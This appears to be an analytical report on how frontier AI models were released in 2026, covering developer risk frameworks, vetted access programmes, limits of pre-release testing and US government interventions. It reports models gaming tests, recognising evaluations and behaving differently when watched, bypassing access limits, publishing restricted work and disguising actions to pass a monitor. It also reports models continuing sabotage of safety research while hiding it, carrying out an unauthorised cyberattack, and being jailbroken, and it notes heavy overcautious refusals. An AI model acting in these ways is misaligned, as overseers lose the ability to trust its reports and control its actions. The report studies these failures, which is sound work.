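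Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims, some with smaller claims beneath them. For example, it considers severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. This format lets a critic challenge the weakest step. But honest readers could disagree about whether "somewhat likely" is good enough, a problem an army avoids by setting a required reliability of 90 per cent.

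OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, approves of how the 2025 version connects tests with safeguards, but criticizes it for barely specifying how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A developer could therefore follow every step and still release a model on weak evidence.

### Who decides, and what rivals can change

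At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The board can reverse their decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before each stage.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to its chief executive and a senior officer responsible for the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers, so Anthropic cannot choose sympathetic ones on its own.

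Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls this section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Outside evaluators are getting more access to AI models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code and training data when an assessment needs them. Apollo will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Because the evaluators can inspect the evidence themselves, the arrangement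 resembles the F-35's joint test team more than a signed certificate from an ally, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

This evidence may matter less if a competitor releases first. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes the clause to growing commercial pressure.

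Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Version 3.1 of the policy added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but does not require it to.

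A good argument for such clauses is that a developer protects few people by holding back its model if criminals can already use a rival's, and it may lose customers to the less careful company. But each developer can make this argument about the others. Each additional dangerous model may add little risk, yet together they give criminals more choices and more chances to find a weak safeguard. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the condition doesn't require much if the rival has almost none.

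### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access too.

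Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers, some less careful, to build similar models soon. Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had access to such models.

A head start is useful only if defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can find them. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that the model helped them search. The number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of safety, because after a flaw is found, the software company still has to write a correction and its customers have to install it. A growing list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to anyone who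 stole it.

In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It has since replaced Mythos Preview with stronger models and opened a Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for access to advanced abilities. Because the models are hosted, decisions about access have remained reversible. In 2026 export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it to some American organisations with the government's approval.

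Wider releases now rely heavily on safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5, which is available to ordinary customers, rediscovered 81.3 per cent of a set of known software flaws when its safeguards were off. This was slightly more than the 78.3 per cent rediscovered by Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use. Anthropic therefore had to rely on safeguards to limit access to this ability in Opus 5.5, as it had relied on vetting for Mythos.

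### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to admit more people and check who they were when it started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Its models refused fewer security requests from individuals who verified their identity with a photograph of a government document. Selected organisations could get models with looser limits.

In April, about a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI added more tiers. Users in the highest tier could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that the model can analyse a finished program without the source code. Defenders can use this to check suspicious software for hidden malware.

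According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI argued that access should depend on who the user is, how they use the model and other signs of trust. A single rule for the whole model would treat a hospital's security team the same as a gang attacking the hospital, since both may ask the same question. The company planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview.

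The difference was smaller for the most capable tools. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's best tools still required a separate application, and doubted that this was very different from Anthropic's approach. The two schemes have since become more similar, because security teams can now apply to Anthropic as well. OpenAI announced a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. The company also plans to widen access and loosen some cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

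An identity check shows who a person is but not what they intend to do. It probably deters some criminals, because OpenAI can trace misuse to a name. It is much less useful against someone who has a stolen passport or a government's help, and it may exclude honest researchers who won't send identity documents to a private company.

### Who gets to defend themselves

Under both schemes, a company decides who gets the best defensive tools. A small firm outside the first group may run the same kind of software as a Glasswing partner, but it has to wait for that partner to share a fix. The selection can also look self-interested, because launch partners Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all agreed to invest in Anthropic. A neutral body would probably have chosen them too, since billions of people depend on their systems, but it might have chosen differently among hospitals, water companies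 and poorer countries.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" decide who receives early access. This could bring in a wider range of users. It would also protect auditors, who may soften their findings if the developer can end their access for criticising it. The board would need technical staff and good security, and would take time to choose recipients. If a model has a head start of only a few months, that delay could use up much of it. The board could set the criteria before the next model exists, rather than choose recipients itself, and hear appeals from organisations that the developer rejects.

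Giving more defenders access also creates more logins that outsiders could steal. Suppose each of 50 organisations lets 50 employees use a restricted model, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of a login. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then about 22 per cent. With 200 such organisations, it is 63 per cent. The real rates could be much higher or lower, and one careless contractor could expose many accounts at once. A stolen login is still far less serious than the LLaMA leak, because the developer can close the account once it notices the theft. It may not notice quickly if the thief asks the same kinds of questions as a security team.

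Vetting also limits what a developer can learn from an early stage. If 200 trusted organisations use a model for six months without attacking anyone, that is very weak evidence of what criminals would do with it, because the developer chose the users for their good behaviour. The early stage can reveal technical faults and show how useful the model is to defenders. To find out whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, the developer has to hire people to attack them.

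## What tests before release miss in an AI model

Hired attackers can report only the weaknesses they think to look for. Everyone who tests an AI model before release has this problem, because a model has no specification like the scout vehicle's. An army can require the vehicle's sensor to detect another vehicle at eight kilometres in rain, and then test whether it does. Nobody can list everything a model should do, because its users may include students, surgeons and thieves, and they can type whatever they like.

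### Testing without a specification

Besides allowing too few attempts, testers can underestimate an ability by asking the wrong questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every other model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that a fixed set could understate the ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

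A model can also make a measurement unreliable by cheating. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, could complete on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods unusually often. METR did not consider its estimate robust because the result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

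Customers change the system the developer tested by connecting the model to their own files and programs and writing standing instructions for it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' requests more often than its predecessor did, and that instructions stressing persistence could make this worse. A developer can test some likely combinations of tools and instructions, but not every one its customers will use.

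The developer also changes the model after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. A change to the scout vehicle's display software should not affect its engine, but further training adjusts the same weights that produce all of a model's answers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and then misbehave in use. Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each came from a test. They can also count how often the model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before its answer.

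The best-known count of how often a model recognises that it is being tested comes from an experimental training run at OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the share of samples in which the model explicitly recognised an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during the run. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In March 2026, OpenAI added in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the run was part of the original training of o3, which it later released, and came before any safety training. The run included no alignment tests, so the model had not learned to recognise them by practising on them.

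The figures from 2026 vary with the model and the test:

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, an unfinished version | Mentions of an alignment test, in Apollo's tests | 43% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 16% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Signs of recognition when the UK AI Security Institute gave it ordinary safety research | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Signs of recognition when the institute placed it in the middle of sabotage | 9% |
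| Twelve models from several developers | Ability to tell tests from real use when asked directly | 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing |

The fall from 43 to 16 per cent may not be an improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that the newer model may recognise tests less often, or may recognise them without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always mention it. Later that month it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models had.

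The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the model will rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. But a model could also hide the ability by answering dishonestly, which they did not check for.

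Test results are hard to correct when a model recognises tests without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 20 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent, which is close to the truth. If it suspects 80 per cent, they will measure 2 per cent. Testers who look only at what the model writes cannot tell which case they have.

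The evidence is mixed on how much real models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. The model secretly broke rules more often when they removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the remarks directly. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. In OpenAI's o3 run, too, misbehaviour stayed at a similarly high rate or rose in many of the alignment tests while the model increasingly recognised that it was being tested.

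The effect probably differs between models and between tests, so developers have to check for it each time. Training can also hide the signs. In one test that gave the model an incentive to falsify records, falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of the training run and the released version of o3, and reasoning about graders or monitors fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its reasons.

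Testers can make their tests more realistic, but Hobbhahn says this now takes much longer. Models have some facts wrong, such as today's date, so an accurate detail can make a scenario look fake to them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of at least one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Declining was more useful than reporting a good result that nobody could interpret.

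### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can also miss a fault that the model does not hide. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

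The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it decided to launch on the basis of the good results despite the testers' impressions.

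The user trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. Most people enjoy some flattery, so a larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's rules also limited which test results could stop a launch. The safety tests that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for deception and hallucination (making up facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. Personality problems were not formally a reason to block a release, and the expert testers had no veto.

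OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback. It also promised to publish the known limitations of every update, however small.

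These changes address the failure, but it is hard to base a release rule on a tester's vague doubt. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine. If these false alarms are common, they will delay many good updates, and managers will learn to ignore them. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts before every launch and comparing them with later complaints.

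### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now also tests models on real requests without showing the answers to users. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write another. An automated grader then checked the new answers for policy violations. From the results, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its policy on harassment.

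This method can detect harms too rare for a small trial, and real conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is in a test. OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The typical estimate differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting finished work. The method also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model.

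But the requests come from people who were talking to an older model, so they don't include the new things people will ask for when a model can do something the old one couldn't. The test also stops after one answer, so it can't show how a flattered user would respond over the following week. The sample for GPT-5.6 Sol excluded conversations that contained images, and it excluded users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

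### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI discovered during a limited first stage what its tests had missed. The general-purpose model was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. Only some staff could use it, under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it bypassed limits on outside access and published work that it should have shared only inside the company. In another, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past an automated check. OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to a result nobody would have approved.

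OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened. It also made the model's work easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. After that, it restored limited access with continued monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards succeed.

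The staged approach worked here in that OpenAI found the fault before it gave the model to the public. But the evidence for restoring access is thin. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or how many actions its monitor missed, and it does not mention any standard it had set beforehand. The replayed cases also came from the kind of incident the safeguards were designed to stop, so they are weak evidence about other kinds.

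A good result after such repairs is also ambiguous. In its March post on o3, OpenAI warned that training models to pass tests built from detected misbehaviour could favour models that behave well only when watched. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI reports that better results on its new tests did lead to safer behaviour in actual use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI can count only the misbehaviour that its monitoring detects.

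A model can also affect people outside the company during an internal stage. OpenAI's model published an improvement to a public programming contest. The improvement was harmless in this case, and OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but outsiders had already seen it and built on it.

### Testing by government institutes

A developer may be too optimistic about its own model, so outside testers are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the developers. In 2024 the American center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release.

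How much testers find depends heavily on what they can read. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let the British institute read the model's full reasoning. In one test, the institute placed the model in situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun, and the model actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user, so a tester who read only the messages to the user could have missed most of them. The institute found no confirmed sabotage when it gave the model ordinary research tasks, but warned that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and that the tests covered few scenarios.

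Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers can no longer assess deception just by sending prompts and reading the answers, because models can recognise tests and adapt. It calls for white-box access, which lets testers examine the calculations inside a model. METR also needs information about how developers use their models. When its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

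Testers also need the version that the public will get, and enough time to examine it. According to eido-askayo (2026), a blogger summarising OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, the British institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said the final version blocked the serious attacks that outside testers had found. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but the institute could not confirm this because the version it received had a configuration problem, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

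As far as I know, neither institute can legally block a release, but the launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that official pressure can slow a developer. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group, and called this a short-term step while it worked with the US administration on a process for future releases. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the government cleared the model on 26 June under a voluntary framework. General release followed on 9 July. This does not show that a bad test result would have stopped the release.

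A developer could make outside test results more binding without waiting for a law. For example, it could promise that if the British institute finds a universal jailbreak, it will not release the model until the institute has checked the fix on the final version. Without such a promise, an institute that fails to persuade a developer has nobody to appeal to, unlike the Army's specialists under the 2013 rules. The promise would cause some delay, and the institute would need enough staff to keep that delay short.

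### What a small trusted group cannot show

Even good outside tests and a careful first stage involve few people. Suppose 200 trusted users each send a model 25 messages a day for 60 days, for a total of 300,000 messages. If a certain harm occurs once in ten million messages, the group has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. A public service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

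OpenAI partly makes up for the lack of hostile users with automated attacks, and used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It planned to continue the search after release, which is sensible because the public includes people with methods that nobody at the company has thought of. When one of them posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people without any skill can use it within a day.

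Other effects appear only when many people use the same model. If it suggests the same insecure code to 50,000 programmers, one attack may work against all their products, although each programmer sees only a small mistake. The way people use a model also changes. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. A trial of a coding assistant by a group of engineers would not have revealed this.

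A developer can look for some of these effects during a wider stage of release if it chooses the first users at random. After three months, it can ask both these users and people still waiting for the model about their sleep, their friendships or the decisions they regret, and compare the answers. This comparison is no longer possible once everyone has the model.

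## Release decisions on AI models in 2026

Developers rarely have three months to compare their users with people on a waiting list. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government had days or weeks to decide who could use several new models. The main fear about Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was that criminals would use them to break into computers. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra might take actions that an honest user had not authorised.

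| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainty | Whether a way past Fable's filters gave attackers anything new | Whether the safeguards were good enough for a model this skilled at finding software flaws | Whether the model could attack well-defended systems unaided, and whether safeguards could prevent this | Whether the model would stay within its authorised scope |
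| Evidence | A report by Amazon researchers on one technique, and tests by Anthropic and outsiders | OpenAI's tests, then government tests | OpenAI's tests and expert assessments | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Restriction | No use by foreign nationals, which in practice meant no use by anyone | Access for about 20 approved customers | Limits on internal work, then on the strongest cyber functions | No public release |
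| What would lift it | Government approval, with no published standard | White House clearance, with no published standard | OpenAI's confidence in the model's "calibration" | Unclear |

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. The general public got Fable 5, but if its filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data.

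Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Outside testing gave some support for this confidence. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak. Fable also refused every harmful request from another outside tester, including some disguised with 30 publicly known tricks. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic went ahead because it thinks no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that its monitoring would catch an attacker first.

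The filters also had a safety margin. Suppose a filter scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and most real attacks score above 70. If Anthropic blocks everything above 40 instead of 70, it stops more attacks but also refuses a lot of ordinary security work. Even if someone then tricks the filter into scoring requests 20 points too low, they can get answers only to requests that deserve a score of 60 or less, and most of those are harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Security professionals joked about Fable's refusals on launch day, according to an open letter quoted by Defense One (2026).

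### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo to the Commerce Secretary, says the department used a 2018 export control law to require a licence for the model, and calls this "a significant new application" of such powers.

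The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its filters, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one, known as a proof of concept. Such code can help attackers, but it also helps defenders understand what they have to protect.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is right, Amazon had found a gap in Fable's filters, but the gap did not expose a new danger.

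Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the AI security company Corridor, organised the open letter. Over 40 people had signed it within two days of the shutdown, including Sophos's chief executive and a security researcher at Nvidia, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, while attackers could do the same things with other models, including Chinese ones.

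Stamos went further, telling reporters after reading an analysis of Amazon's research that almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis for this action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. That overstates the case, because the researchers did get past a filter meant to stop them. The dispute is about whether this gave anyone a dangerous ability, and the public evidence on that favours the critics. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and many of the signatories work for companies that sell or use security software. Officials may also have known something they did not share. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had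 offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Even if officials were right to worry, the directive did not fit the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, so a rule based on nationality would not have stopped criminals inside the United States. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters to bypass and went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Officials probably chose export law because it let them act fastest.

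Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The open letter asked for something similar, including time for a company to repair a fault before the government acts. An Army programme with a conditional release at least got a written list of its faults. A short deadline for repairs would have suited Fable, since Anthropic could monitor Fable's users in the meantime. Allowing time for repairs would be much riskier if a jailbreak let strangers attack a power grid.

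### How the models came back

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved it on 26 June for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could check the short list of organisations using it, whereas Fable's safety depended on filters that anyone in the world could try to bypass.

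Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company says the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought this of the old safeguards too, the case for the shutdown looks weaker, but only Anthropic has reported the centre's opinion.

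The new filter would be less effective against repeated attempts. If the technique still worked on 1 per cent of independent attempts, a person who made 100 would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring should catch some people who try that often, and Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so by its own account, Anthropic took some useful help away from customers to block something that was never very dangerous.

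The government published no test that Fable had to pass. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #76* cites reports of a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. Another developer could not use these promises about conduct to work out how strong its own filters need to be.

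### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
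- How easily can an attacker learn the technique?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets a 0 whatever the other answers are. Amazon's technique would probably get a 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

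Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. When no other tool could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to judge a jailbreak at a given time, but the standard changes as models improve. Each new release adds to what attackers already have, so an ability that would score 3 this year could score 0 next year if several companies have released it by then. The lower score is fair if defenders have used the time to repair their software, but otherwise the ability is as dangerous as before and more people have it. Assessors could report both how dangerous the ability is and how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have.

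The scale applies to failures of the filters. Anthropic has also published what the filters are supposed to block, in four categories:

| Category | Example | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Blocks it |
| High-risk, with honest uses | Breaking into a client's network to test it | Blocks it for now |
| Low-risk, with honest uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allows many requests, but blocks a large share |
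| Harmless | Repairing a known flaw | Allows it, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic says it will keep blocking the high-risk uses until it can better limit them to people it knows to be honest. Whether a break-in is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether the network's owner agreed, so better test results for the model would not be enough. The condition is clear, but Anthropic has not said how reliable the checks on users would have to be.

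### GPT-5.6 Sol and the June executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

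Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days. The order puts this period before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select, though press reports usually describe it as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait 30 days for the government's tests, plus however long the partners' stage lasts. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department still used the 2018 export law against Anthropic.

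OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The article says the government had never before asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. No law seems to have required it, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's best models offline, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

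OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical level. The company said it was releasing the model in phases partly because its tests could not cover every way of using it or combining it with other tools. It also wanted to learn, with help from 20 approved customers, whether the safeguards would get in the way of ordinary work.

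Little is known about the government's criteria. An anonymous source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, to choose customers, OpenAI sent names to the government and the government responded. It also reports critics' concern that officials could favour some companies over others, because there are no published criteria and no appeal. A security firm that the government left out would not know whether it had failed a check or had never been considered.

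OpenAI said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. But it accepted the preview as the quickest way to reach everyone else.

Citing Axios, Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the full launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Forkast dates the clearance earlier, to 26 June, but probably means the preview.

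A 13-day delay is short and would be well worth it if the government's testers found a serious weakness. But the government published no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model because of the tests.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an enemy could learn which attacks worry the United States. But it could publish the threshold without revealing any questions, just as OpenAI publishes a one-sentence description of its Critical level. By early August officials had briefed some companies on a framework, but according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it did not define what counts as a sufficient national risk. Companies also did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to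 their models.

### GPT-6 Astra and the attack on Hugging Face

The government had concentrated on who could buy GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, however, models that OpenAI was testing internally planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not find out about the attack until a week later. It had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but restricting who can buy a model does not protect against attacks during the developer's own testing.

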